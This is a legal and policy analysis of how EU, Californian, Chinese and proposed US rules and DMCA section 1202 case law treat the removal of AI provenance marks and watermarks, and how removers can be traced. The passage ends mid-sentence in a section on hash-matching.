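Requiring platforms to keep these signals raises a serious privacy objection, because location data can reveal where a photograph was taken and a signature can reveal who took it. The EU's guidelines tell developers not to process information about a file's creator for marking purposes. California's ban on stripping covers data that cannot reasonably identify a user, but it also covers digital signatures, which the Act defines as identifying "the user or entity" that vouches for the data. The Act exempts platforms from keeping or displaying personal information, but that exemption applies only to the duties to detect, display and allow inspection, which are in a separate clause from the ban. A platform might therefore have to keep a signature that names a photographer who would rather be anonymous. For someone filming abuses, it is safest to remove the signature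 before uploading, which the platform rules do not forbid.

Platforms could also cite privacy to avoid the rule. The Act requires developers to put a unique identifier in each file, and a developer with account records might be able to trace it to a user, so a platform could claim that the whole mark falls outside the ban. A court should resist this argument, because the ban would then cover almost none of the marks the Act requires.

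The Consumer Technology Association told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that California was legislating "before the tools for compliance are widely available". Consumer Reports replied that the law would speed up the adoption of standards that large companies were already developing. Storage would be a small part of the cost. If a platform received 100 million marked files a day and kept a 20-kilobyte manifest for each, it would store 730 terabytes in a year. Storing that much would cost about $14,600 a month at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Rewriting the software that processes uploads would cost far more, and a forum with just over two million users has fewer engineers than Meta to do it. California reduces the burden by letting platforms link to somebody else's viewer.

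Copyright owners feared the 2025 law would encourage piracy because it let a platform meet the inspection duty by offering users a copy of the content with its data attached, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 2713. The amended version lets users download only the data, in a format that nobody can easily attach to unrelated content. This should also make forgery a little harder.

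A better reason for caution is that the signals can be unreliable. Meta had already upset photographers by labelling their retouched pictures as AI-made. The law firm Crowell warned that detection tools could create a false sense of security, which sophisticated attackers would exploit. Becker saw a related danger in visible labels, because people may assume that anything without one is authentic. California's amended wording addresses part of this problem by requiring a platform to show reliably whether the data identifies the content as AI-made, but not to guarantee that the data is right. A notice such as "the file's record names Sora" would be accurate even if somebody had forged the record. It would also be more useful to a careful reader than "AI Info", though a careless reader may not notice the difference.

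Free speech is the objection most likely to decide the American cases. The challengers to AB 2655 argued that it would chill political speech and force platforms to censor users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. AB 853 does not require platforms to remove content and applies to every subject, so the censorship complaint has little force against it. But it does compel platforms to publish a notice. American courts are more willing to accept compulsory notices that are factual and uncontroversial, especially in advertising, but it is unclear how far they would accept a label next to a political video. California's best argument is that the platform would only be repeating what is in the file and could add its own comment.

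The objection is stronger against the Indian rules, and to a lesser extent the Chinese ones, because they require platforms to judge content that arrives with no signal. An Indian platform risks losing its safe harbour if it misses a fake, but the rules provide no comparable penalty for labelling a genuine video as AI-made. It therefore has a reason to label too much, and a real recording of police violence could be labelled synthetic.

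## Is removing a mark unlawful, and can the remover be found?

Platform rules can do little about a clip whose marks a user erased before uploading it, but the law could hold that user responsible for the erasure. In the example, one person ordered the clip, erased its marks and posted it, but different people often do these things. A comedian might publish a labelled parody, a stranger might crop out the label, and somebody else might post the cropped version believing it to be real. The seller of the removal tool may not know any of them. In the EU and the United States, the law regulates the removal less than any other part of this chain.

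### Private users under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act does not require users to leave a mark in place, but it does require deployers to label deepfakes. A business that erases a generator's marks from a deepfake clip and posts it without a label breaches the Act by failing to label it, and would do so even if it had left the hidden marks in place.

Individuals acting in a purely personal capacity do not have that duty, even when they post a deepfake on social media. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an activity is professional if the person regularly earns money from it or does it as part of a business or freelance work. Somebody who posted the false confession out of spite would be exempt, but a rival firm, or the owner of a deepfake channel with regular advertising income, would have to label it. If an employee made the clip on the employer's instructions, the employer would be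 responsible. A business outside the EU is also covered if it posts a deepfake on the open internet.

The exemption applies regardless of audience size, so a private person's fake can reach millions without a label. But it removes only the user's duty under the AI Act. The developer must still mark the clip, and other laws still apply to the person who posts it.

Data protection law is one of them. The General Data Protection Regulation also exempts personal and household activity, but the Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003), under the previous law, that this exemption does not cover publishing personal data online to an unlimited audience. The Regulation therefore probably applies to the user who faked the confession. If it does, the woman can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss.

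The labelling duty is narrower for text. As the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, it generally applies only to text published to inform people about matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that destroys the watermark by rewriting an AI draft would not normally breach any duty.

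The AI Act also has no rule specifically for sellers of removal tools, although its marking duty might apply to some of them. A tool that redraws a picture with a generative model is an AI system that manipulates images, so Article 50(2) could require the seller to mark the output. The seller would rely on the exception for systems that do not substantially alter the user's input. The Commission's examples of minor alterations include compression and noise reduction. A regeneration attack that leaves the picture looking the same resembles both. Erasing a visible "AI-generated" notice is harder to defend as minor, because one factor in the test is whether the edit changes the content's meaning.

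### What a developer's terms can do

The EU's Code of Practice deals with removal partly by requiring signatories to state in their terms or documentation that removing metadata is banned. The European Commission's text allows exceptions for legitimate purposes such as security audits and research. For open-source systems, signatories need only tell users that leaving the marks in place is good practice.

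Signatories also promise not to offer or promote tools meant to circumvent machine-readable marks. This promise covers watermarks, whereas the clause in the terms need only mention metadata. Google's option to delete the visible watermark seems compatible with the promise because the invisible one stays. Plain text has no metadata, so the Code does not require Anthropic to forbid users from removing the watermark by paraphrasing.

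Users can sometimes get unmarked text without removing anything. Anthropic's *How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content* warns that six older models may not reliably produce the watermark if the user changes "temperature" or similar settings, which control how much the model varies its choice of words. A ban on removal would not apply to someone who only changed a setting.

Breaking the terms is not in itself a crime. If the developer sued for breach of contract instead of closing the account, it would usually have to prove a loss, and a false clip of a stranger causes the developer little loss that a court would recognise. The terms also bind only people who accepted them. Somebody who downloads a clip from social media and erases its marks may never have dealt with the developer, even though the Code's drafters want the prohibition to cover "any other third party". The drafters accept that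 enforcement "cannot be guaranteed".

A closed account is a weak punishment for someone who can open another or switch to an open model. The clause is more useful to the developer, because it gives the developer a clear reason to act against a user who may not have broken any other rule.

### China's ban on removal

Article 10 of China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) forbids any organisation or individual to maliciously delete, alter, fabricate or conceal the required labels, or to provide tools or services that help others do so. People who post AI content must also declare it.

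Unlike the AI Act, the Measures do not exempt personal posts. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou who posted an AI-made video of his "new Maybach" as a joke in August 2025, and old friends rang to ask for loans. If he had posted it a month later, when the Measures were in force, he would have had to declare that it was AI-made. In the EU, a private person could post the same video without a label.

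The Measures do not define "maliciously". Somebody who crops a picture to fit a page probably does nothing wrong. A seller might argue that its removal tool is for designers who want clean images, but that argument is less convincing because designers can get them lawfully without the tool. The Measures let a developer supply output without a visible label on request, if its user agreement explains the user's own labelling duties and it keeps the relevant logs for at least six months.

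Reported enforcement has mostly targeted unlabelled posts. In February 2026, China's internet regulator ordered platforms to remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 pieces of content, according to Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026). In May, the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) recorded a much larger removal. Neither report distinguishes posts whose label was deleted from posts that never had one.

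Losing an account does not compensate a victim. A Chinese law article, *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* ("Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations"), criticises the Measures for having no rules on remedies and for not making clear how a labelling breach affects liability for infringing someone's rights.

### What the American bills would ban

US federal law has no general ban on removing AI marks, though a copyright provision protects some information about a work's author and owner. Three Senate bills would add rules, but none appears to have become law. The COPIED Act had not moved since it was referred to a committee in April 2025, according to *S. 1396* (2025) on the bill tracker LegisLetter. Senators Schatz, Curtis and Warner introduced the AI Labeling Act on 25 June 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images*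 (2026). The NO FAKES Act has come furthest. On 24 June it reached the Senate's calendar, the list of bills ready for debate (BillTrack50, 2026).

The table compares what the bills would do with the rules in the EU and China.

| | Person who removes the mark | Person who posts the unmarked file | Seller of the removal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No ban | Must label a deepfake, unless acting privately | No specific ban |
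| China's Measures | Unlawful if malicious | Must declare AI content | Unlawful to supply tools for malicious removal |
| AI Labeling Act (US bill) | No ban on deletion alone | Unlawful if done knowingly and for financial benefit | Unlawful if the seller promotes the tool for removal |
| COPIED Act (US bill) | Unlawful if it furthers an unfair or deceptive practice in commerce | No specific ban | No specific ban |
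| NO FAKES Act (US bill) | No ban | Liable for an unauthorised replica, marked or not | No specific ban |

The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) is the only one of the three aimed at removal tools. It would cover a tool that is mainly designed and promoted for removing the required disclosures in a way likely to deceive people, that has little other use and is promoted for removal, or that is marketed for removal with an intent to deceive. Each test depends on how the seller promotes the tool. A website advertising that it erases the Sora logo would be at risk, but the same software sold as a photo restorer might not be.

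A court could award up to $2,500 for each act, product or service, or up to $25,000 for each violation, and could triple the sum for a repeat violation within three years. A website that removed the marks from 1,000 videos could owe $2.5 million if a court counted each removal as a separate service. Only the federal government, the states, and AI developers or platforms harmed by the violation could sue, so the woman in the example could not. The user who erased the marks from her clip would probably not be liable under the bill, because he added no false information and made no money.

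The bill would let researchers remove marks in good faith to test how robust the marks are, but it does not expressly let them publish the removal software. Cao and colleagues could have run their attack on SynthID under this exemption, but whether they could release the code would depend on its purpose and how they promoted it.

The COPIED Act, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill (*Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act*), would forbid knowingly removing provenance information "in furtherance of an unfair or deceptive act or practice" in commerce. That would cover someone who strips the provenance information from a fake celebrity advertisement to sell worthless investments, but probably not someone who does it for private revenge. The bill would also require AI tools only to offer users the option of adding provenance information, so anyone planning a fake could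 decline it and have nothing to remove.

The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would give every individual a right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness, whether or not the replicas carried marks. Telling viewers that a replica is AI-made would be no defence. A private person who knowingly published an unauthorised replica would owe the greater of $5,000 per work or the victim's actual losses plus any profits, so the woman could claim her lost earnings. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, lists news reporting, parody and criticism among the bill's exclusions, but a false confession presented as real would not easily fit any of them.

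A private user who erases the mark from a finished file does not breach California's AI Transparency Act, because the Act places no duty on people who only use a generator.

### When the clip is illegal anyway

Most victims are harmed by what a clip depicts, and existing law often covers that harm whether or not the clip had a mark. Somebody who uses a cloned voice to obtain money commits fraud. The woman in the example could sue the user for defamation, because he published a false statement of fact that cost her a job. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones, and Britain also made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. In such cases, a court may treat the removal of a mark as a sign of intent.

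Removing a mark can matter more in defamation, because the claim depends on what viewers understand. If a comedian posts a clip clearly labeled as parody, a reasonable viewer should not take it as fact. A stranger who crops out the label and reposts the clip may turn a lawful joke into a libel, and the stranger should be liable instead of the comedian.

People who merely repost a clip are harder to sue in the United States, because Section 230 protects users of online services as well as the companies that run them. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied Section 230 to a woman who had reposted somebody else's allegedly defamatory article. Someone who cuts off the label before reposting has a weaker defence, because they helped create the false impression. English law treats repeating a libel as publishing it, though innocent distributors have some defences.

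A seller of a removal tool is usually liable under general law only if it knew enough about the wrong. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to supply an article, including software, knowing that it is designed for use in fraud or intending it to be used that way. In the United States, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a company is liable for aiding somebody else's wrong only if it participated consciously and culpably. A website that erases logos for anyone who uploads a video will rarely know what a particular customer plans. Neither rule gives much protection to a seller who advertises to scammers or helps a customer after learning of the plan.

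### How investigators find the person

Removing a mark hides which system made a clip but does not delete the platform's record of the account that uploaded it. That record is usually the best place to start looking for the person who removed the mark.

Most AI marks would not identify a person even if nobody removed them. The EU Code suggests recording the name of the system, the company and the time of creation, but the Commission's guidelines advise against naming the creator. Anthropic says nobody can trace its text watermark to a person, an organisation or a chat. An investigator can use an intact mark to find the developer, whose account records may identify the user.

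A Maryland case that ended in April 2025 closely resembles the example. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which a high school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Police concluded that the school's athletic director had made it with AI. Their evidence included school network records showing searches for AI tools, and a recovery phone number they linked to him on the email account that first sent the recording. He accepted a conviction for disrupting school operations without admitting guilt, and was sentenced to four months in jail.

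Shortly before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice. Investigators used telephone records to trace the calls through phone companies to the firm that placed them. Separately, a security company judged from the audio that the voice came from ElevenLabs' generator, and ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, admitted commissioning them, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

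Sometimes the victims already know the person responsible. In April 2026 an Ohio man became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, after a campaign of harassment that included AI-made sexual images of women he knew.

None of these identifications relied on a provenance signal. But the cases that reach court are ones investigators solved, so they are poor evidence of how often careful users escape. Someone who opens a throwaway account through a service that hides their internet address leaves investigators much less to find.

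A private victim usually needs a court's help to obtain account records. In the United States she can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the judge to let her subpoena the platform. Many courts first require her to try to notify the anonymous user and to produce evidence supporting her claim, following *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001) and *Doe v. Cahill* (2005). English courts can order a company that was innocently involved in a wrong to identify the wrongdoer. The platform may have only an email address and an IP address, so she may need a second order against the internet provider.

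The NO FAKES Act would make identification faster. A victim would send a court clerk a copy of her complaint to the platform, a draft subpoena, and a sworn declaration that she will use the name only to protect her rights under the Act. If the papers were in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena without a judge weighing the evidence. A victim probably could not use this process to subpoena the developer of a generator unless that company had registered with the Copyright Office as an online service.

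A developer's records could help if the platform's records don't identify the remover. In a child exploitation case that became public in October 2025, US agents obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records on a suspect who had told an undercover officer about his ChatGPT prompts. The agents had already largely identified him from personal details he had revealed. In the example, investigators have the finished clip but no prompts, so the developer would have to search its stored output for a match and then look up the account.

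That search is possible only if the developer kept the output. Under the EU Code, companies may log only output. They must let users control what they log and how long they keep it, and they must delete the logs once they have served their purpose. A user planning a fake could presumably choose to have as little logged as possible. The Code explicitly does not commit companies to keeping prompts.

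China's system makes tracing easier. Hidden labels must contain the developer's name or code and a reference number for the content, and China's earlier rules on synthetic media require services to verify users' real identities, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) summarises an article in which a senior official at the internet regulator presents labelling as a way to find out who generated content, as well as whether it is AI-made. But the required label is ordinary metadata, so someone who deletes it also removes the reference number, unless the developer has added a watermark, which the Measures encourage but do not require.

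### Should a mark identify the user?

Developers could close part of this gap by hiding a user identifier in the content, as *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* proposes. If the identifier survived, an investigator could find the person who generated a clip even when someone else had posted it. This would work best against careless fraudsters. The user in the example would probably have erased the identifier along with the other marks.

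Naming a user also requires stronger evidence than naming a company. Suppose a developer gives each of its 10 million users a random 100-bit identifier, and an investigator accepts any match of at least 70 bits. An unmarked picture has about four chances in 100,000 of matching a particular user that closely, so it would match about 390 of the 10 million by chance. Requiring 80 bits reduces the expected number of false matches to about 0.006, but an attacker can then defeat the mark by damaging just over 20 bits instead of just over 30.

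Watermarks that identify a chatbot's user could seriously harm anonymous speakers. If a civil servant leaking a memo used a chatbot to rewrite it in a neutral style so that colleagues could not recognise the author, the watermark would expose the source. The need to disguise writing style is growing. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words of Unpublished Work* (2026) reports that Claude named the journalist Kelsey Piper from a short unpublished passage. It did less well with her friends who had published little, and once named two close friends of the real author. The EU Code addresses a similar danger by requiring any logs to respect the protection of journalists' sources.

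Even without traceable marks, a procedure meant to help victims can reveal who lawful speakers are. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) explains that under the bill, a satirist who wanted a platform to restore a wrongly removed clip would have to provide a notarised signature, an address, a phone number and an email address. The platform would then send a copy to the complainant. Anyone who knowingly made a false complaint would owe at least $25,000, but EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) argues that the bill's remedies are too weak to deter malicious complaints. An anonymous critic of a powerful person might reasonably leave the clip offline.

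A developer could reduce the danger by putting a random number in each file, keeping the list that links numbers to accounts separately, and opening it only on a judge's order. California's law already requires a unique identifier in each file, so much of this system may soon exist there. The list would still be a target for hackers, and in countries without independent courts the government could demand it.

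On balance, the case for putting users' identities into marks is weak, because the people most worth tracing are the most likely to remove the marks, while honest users and vulnerable sources would remain identifiable. Platforms and developers already hold account records, and a court can order them to disclose those records after hearing the evidence. A more useful reform would require a company to preserve its records of the user for a fixed period once a victim complains, and to disclose them only if a judge agrees. The woman in the example may need weeks to find a lawyer and file a claim, and by then the platform may have deleted the IP address that could identify the user.

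## What have courts decided about stripped copyright metadata?

California's ban on knowingly stripping provenance data takes effect in January 2027, so no court has applied it yet. But photographers have been suing over stripped metadata for more than a decade, under a copyright statute where liability also depends on what the defendant knew. Their cases are the best guide to how judges may treat a platform whose software drops information automatically.

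### Section 1202 and its two knowledge tests

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) added section 1202 to American copyright law. Section 1202 protects copyright management information (CMI), which is information conveyed with a copy of a work that identifies the work, its author or its owner, or gives the terms for using it. CMI also includes numbers, symbols and links that refer to such information. A credit printed under a newspaper picture is CMI, and a name in a file's metadata can be too.

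Section 1202(b) forbids intentionally removing copyright management information (CMI) without permission from the copyright owner or the law. It also forbids distributing a work while knowing that its CMI was removed without such permission. In both cases, the claimant must also prove that the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that its act would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement. A claimant who succeeds can choose statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation instead of proving a loss.

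Both tests are easy to meet when the same person removes the credit and copies the work. In *Mango v. BuzzFeed* (2020), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld $5,000 in DMCA damages against BuzzFeed. The news site had published a photograph without permission and credited it to someone other than the photographer. Because BuzzFeed was itself the infringer, it had every reason to know that the wrong credit would conceal an infringement.

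### Why the photographers lost

Robert Stevens and Steven Vandel photographed houses for estate agents. They kept the copyright and licensed the pictures to the agents, who uploaded them to shared property databases that ran on CoreLogic's software. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Stevens v. CoreLogic, Inc.* (2018), the software saved a smaller copy of each picture to make pages load faster, and deleted the original. CoreLogic had built the software partly from ready-made code that could not read or write Exif data, so the smaller copies lost any Exif data the photographers had added.

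The photographers sued in May 2014. Within a few months CoreLogic changed its software to copy the Exif data back, although the photographers said it still dropped the IPTC fields, where they could enter a name and a copyright notice. CoreLogic won without a trial. In the *Order Granting Defendant Motion for Summary Judgment* (2016), the judge noted that the photographers had no evidence that missing metadata had led to an infringement, and that neither had ever used metadata to track down an infringer.

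The Ninth Circuit agreed in June 2018. The photographers had argued that somebody might now use their pictures undetected, because the software had impaired one way of identifying copies. The judges replied that this is possible whenever anyone removes CMI, so accepting it as sufficient would make the requirement of knowledge about infringement meaningless. A claimant must show that the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, the probable effect of its actions. According to Justia's *Stevens v. CoreLogic, Inc.* (2018), future infringement had to be likely but need not be certain, and the photographers had produced no evidence that CoreLogic knew its software carried even a substantial risk of it.

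Victor Elias, who photographs hotels, had a better case. He put his name, copyright notice and contact details in the IPTC fields of his pictures, and searching for those words helped him find copies online. Hotels passed the pictures to Ice Portal (later part of Shiji), which supplied them to travel sites such as Expedia. Shiji's software converted each picture into JPEG files of standard sizes, sometimes erasing the metadata. In September 2016 Elias found unauthorised copies on other websites without this information, then discovered that the travel sites' copies lacked it too. Shiji had processed 220 of his pictures. If each counted as one violation, his claim was worth between $550,000 and $5.5 million.

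Photographer Victor Elias lost in the Eleventh Circuit in *Victor Elias Photography, LLC v. Ice Portal, Inc.* (2022). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023, as JURIST reported in *US Supreme Court declines to review dismissal of copyright metadata removal lawsuit* (2023). The appeals court did not decide whether the defendant had removed the metadata intentionally, because it found no evidence that the defendant had the required knowledge about infringement.

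Elias had relied mainly on a 2016 arbitration in which a competitor, Leonardo, accused Shiji of taking pictures from its database and removing the metadata. The judges thought Shiji had learned from this, at most, that its software removed some metadata. It had not learned that copyright owners search for copies by metadata, or that infringers prefer pictures from travel sites because the metadata is already gone. Elias's own searches did not help him either, since nobody had shown that Shiji knew about such searches.

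Elias admitted that he did not know where the infringers had found the images. They might have copied them from the hotels' own websites, where the metadata was intact, and removed it themselves, or they might have taken screenshots. The Eleventh Circuit said that a claimant need not prove that a particular infringement has already happened, but must show an identifiable connection between the removal and an actual or likely infringement.

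Elias's evidence did have a gap, and his licences to the hotels placed no restriction on removing the metadata, which would have made it hard to prove that Shiji acted without permission. The Eleventh Circuit's reasoning is weaker where it follows *Stevens* in holding that a company that strips metadata makes no difference because a determined infringer could strip it without help. Almost all metadata can be stripped this way, so if judges took the argument literally, section 1202 would hardly protect digital photographs. The argument also doesn't account for careless infringers, who copy whatever is on the page and would have left the photographer's name in the file.

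### What a company has to be told

Under these rulings, a company that strips metadata automatically is protected until it has notice of more than the stripping itself. Shiji knew from the arbitration that its software scrubbed metadata, and it still won. A photographer who wants to hold a platform liable should therefore write to it, explaining that she finds infringers by searching for metadata and identifying people who copied her work from its pages. A company that changed nothing after such a letter would struggle to argue that it had no reasonable grounds to expect infringement. The Eleventh Circuit expressly left open the possibility that an earlier legal dispute could give a company that knowledge.

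The companies' victories are a weaker guide to California's new ban, because it requires a platform to know that it is stripping provenance data but not that an infringement will follow. Reporters have told the large platforms that uploads lose their Content Credentials, and have published the results. That notice would probably not be enough to make a platform liable under section 1202, but it might be in California, at least if the platform could feasibly have kept the data.

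### The same test in Europe, with a different result

Article 7 of the EU's 2001 Copyright Directive closely resembles section 1202 because both implement treaties from 1996. It covers "rights-management information", which rightholders provide to identify a work, its author or owner, or the terms of use. EU countries must provide legal protection against anyone who knowingly removes this information without authority and knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, that doing so will help or hide an infringement. Germany put both knowledge conditions into section 95c of its Copyright Act.

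In February 2016 the Hamburg Regional Court forbade Facebook to strip the IPTC metadata from pictures by the German photographer Rainer Steußloff. The photographers' association Freelens supported his case. Because this was a first-instance ruling about one man's photographs, other courts need not follow it, and no higher German court seems to have decided the point.

The difference in remedies may explain part of the contrast. The American judges asked what CoreLogic and Shiji knew when their software processed the pictures. An order to stop applies to future conduct, and by the time a court issues one, the company has heard the photographer's whole case. Each breach of a German court order can also bring a fine of up to €250,000, although the money goes to the state. For a photographer who wants her name to stay in the file, such an order is more useful than an American damages claim that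 fails because she cannot prove the company had the required knowledge.

### The cases against AI developers

Authors, publishers and programmers have brought section 1202 claims against AI companies. Some allege that developers removed names and copyright notices from works before training on them, and others allege that AI systems reproduce works without the notices. These claims appeal to plaintiffs partly because most courts don't require them to apply for copyright registration first, as the owner of an American work must do before suing for ordinary infringement.

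Federal courts hear only claimants who have suffered a concrete harm or face a real risk of one, so much of the argument has been about injury. Two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI in February 2024, and a New York judge dismissed their case that November. According to Debevoise's *Journalists' Lack of Harm Fatal to DMCA Claims Against AI Developer* (2024), the judge held that training on the articles was not the kind of harm that section 1202 addresses, because ChatGPT had not been shown to reproduce them without their copyright management information. Judge Rakoff, of the same court, reached the opposite conclusion in a suit by The Intercept, another news site. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), he considered the harm the same kind of injury to property that copyright suits have always addressed. He therefore let The Intercept's claim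 about removal proceed, and it does not seem to have reached a final judgment.

The Second Circuit ruled two to one for the publishers on 4 December 2026, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*. Raw Story (2026), one of the winning publishers, says the judges accepted that extracting the text of its articles involved unauthorised copying, which is a traditional copyright injury. They sent the case back so that the publishers could amend their complaint. The ruling lets the publishers pursue their case but does not decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

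In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers had published code on GitHub under licences that required anyone copying it to keep the author's name and copyright notice. They alleged that Copilot, an AI coding tool, sometimes reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" without either. In July 2024 the trial judge dismissed the claim, holding that section 1202 covers only identical copies, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024).

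On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), but it considered a different question. The judges accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury. The claim failed because Copilot, as the programmers described it, writes new code that never contained the notices, so it has nothing to remove. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) acknowledges that close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that a defendant removed CMI from an existing copy, although CCIA, a technology trade group, had filed a brief supporting GitHub. The judges would not consider whether the removal had happened during training, because the programmers had forfeited that argument. *GitHub* therefore does not contradict the Raw Story ruling, which is about training.

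For pictures, the Ninth Circuit's question of whether something was removed makes more sense than a rule about identical copies. A platform that shrinks a photograph and drops the photographer's name from the file has removed something, even if hardly any pixels match the original. An image generator that draws a similar picture from a written prompt has not removed anything. A regeneration attack on a watermark also produces new pixels, but a court should treat it as removal because the attacker starts with a marked copy and intends to get rid of the mark.

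The AI cases have settled much less about knowledge. The Southern District of New York (2025) held in April that the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting had stated claims against OpenAI for removing CMI, but that The New York Times had not. At that stage a claimant only has to allege the necessary facts. Stevens and Elias lost at a later stage, when they had to produce evidence, and the publishers haven't reached it yet. The publishers do have an advantage over them, because they accuse OpenAI of both the removal and the infringement, as Mango did with BuzzFeed, and so don't have to predict what third parties will do.

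That advantage disappears if the copying was lawful. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a judge in the Northern District of California found on the evidence before him that Meta's copying of books for training was fair use, an exception to copyright. The CMI claim failed as well, because there was no infringement for the removal to conceal. In *Beyond Infringement*, a student note in the Stanford Law Review, Bersh (2026) argues that Congress never meant section 1202 to sideline the question of whether AI training infringes copyright, and that courts should decide that question on its merits.

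A day after the *GitHub* ruling, Anthropic cited it against a CMI claim by music publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports its bid* (2026). In February, the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of a photographer's CMI claims against the picture agency Shutterstock, as Mealey's reported in *2nd Circuit Revives Photographer's Shutterstock Suit For DMCA Safe Harbor Questions* (2026).

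### Is an "AI-made" mark copyright information?

If the user who made the false confession had stolen the clip from a film studio, erasing the studio's name would clearly fall under section 1202. Erasing a label that identifies the clip as AI-generated probably would not, because the label doesn't include an author, owner or terms of use.

A claimant could reply that CMI includes "other information identifying the work", and that a unique identifier, like those California now requires in AI-generated files, identifies the work. Some judges read the definition broadly. In *Emmerich v. Particle Media* (August 2026), a newspaper company argued that its web addresses were CMI, and the Fifth Circuit suggested they could be, according to Tushnet's *5th Circuit puts its own spin on the server test* (2026). If web addresses can count as CMI, unique identifiers might too.

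But the claim would still fail the test of knowledge about infringement. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a work needs a human author to have copyright. The Copyright Office takes the position that writing prompts does not by itself make someone the author of the result. If a clip has no copyright, nobody can infringe it, so removing its marks conceals no infringement, just as in *Kadrey*.

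Copyright can protect the human work in an AI-assisted clip, such as a script or substantial editing. The user would usually own that copyright, though, so a user who erases the marks from his own clip would usually be acting with the copyright owner's permission.

The developer that attached the mark would be in much the same position as Leonardo, Shiji's competitor, which had inserted its own information into hotels' pictures. The arbitrators rejected Leonardo's claim partly because it did not own the copyright. Their decision does not bind courts, and the statute lets "any person injured" sue, so a developer could still sue, but it would have to point to an infringement. European law looks no more promising, because Article 7 protects only information that rightholders provide.

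The woman in the example can't use these rules either, since nobody owns copyright in their own face. If the user had made the clip from a photograph the woman took of herself, she could perhaps sue over the copying, because she would own the copyright in the photograph. But she still couldn't use these rules, because the AI mark was not information about her rights in it.

An AI mark may get some indirect protection when it shares a manifest with a person's name. If an illustrator paints over an AI-made background and the Content Credentials name her as the author of the painting, her name is copyright management information (CMI). A platform that deletes the whole manifest removes both her name and the AI notice, and she could sue over the removal of her name.

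### Content Credentials on a real photograph

A photographer whose software writes her name, copyright notice and licence terms into the manifest has a much stronger claim, because the picture has a human author and the information is what section 1202 describes. The manifest's signer may refuse to vouch for a name she typed in herself, but that does not matter, because Elias's IPTC fields had no signature and Shiji did not dispute that they were CMI. A manifest that records only the camera model and the time is less useful to her.

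Her watermark may also qualify if it holds an identifier that leads to a stored manifest with her name in it, because that looks like one of the numbers or links the statute covers. An invisible watermark could therefore be legally protected on her photograph but not on a wholly AI-made picture.

She would still have to prove what the platform knew. TikTok and LinkedIn promised to use Content Credentials, so they can hardly claim not to know what a manifest is. But C2PA promotes the standard mainly as a record of origin, not as a way of catching people who copy pictures, so a platform could know what a manifest is for without knowing that removing it will lead to infringement. The platform might also argue that she allowed it to process the file when she agreed to its terms. That defence is much weaker if a stranger uploaded the picture without asking her.

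She has an easier case against a website that downloads her photograph, deletes the manifest and publishes the picture under another name than against any platform. The website would be in BuzzFeed's position, and she would not need to show where anyone else had found a copy.

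## What does hash-matching make platforms responsible for?

Laws that protect provenance signals help only if somebody attached a signal. Hash-matching works without one, because a platform compares the hash of a known copy with the hashes of new uploads. If the woman in the example gave a platform her copy of the false confession, the platform could search for reposts even though the user had erased the metadata, the logo and the watermark.

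Erasing a watermark seldom defeats a perceptual hash, because the hash typically records the broad pattern of light and dark, which a regeneration attack leaves largely intact. Attacking the hash directly can be more effective. In 2022, researchers at Imperial College London made small changes to images that stopped common perceptual hash functions from recognising more than 99.9% of them.

The bigger limit is that a newly generated image isn't on any list until someone reports it. Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes* points out that generative AI can quickly produce new variants that escape existing lists. A user who asks a generator for ten versions of a scene gets ten images with different hashes. So matching could protect the woman from reposts of the clip, but not from the first upload.

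### How often do unrelated pictures match?

Suppose each hash has 64 bits and the platform accepts a match when up to 10 bits differ. If hashes were random, the chance that two unrelated ones match would be the number of hashes within 10 bits of a given one, divided by the number of possible hashes:

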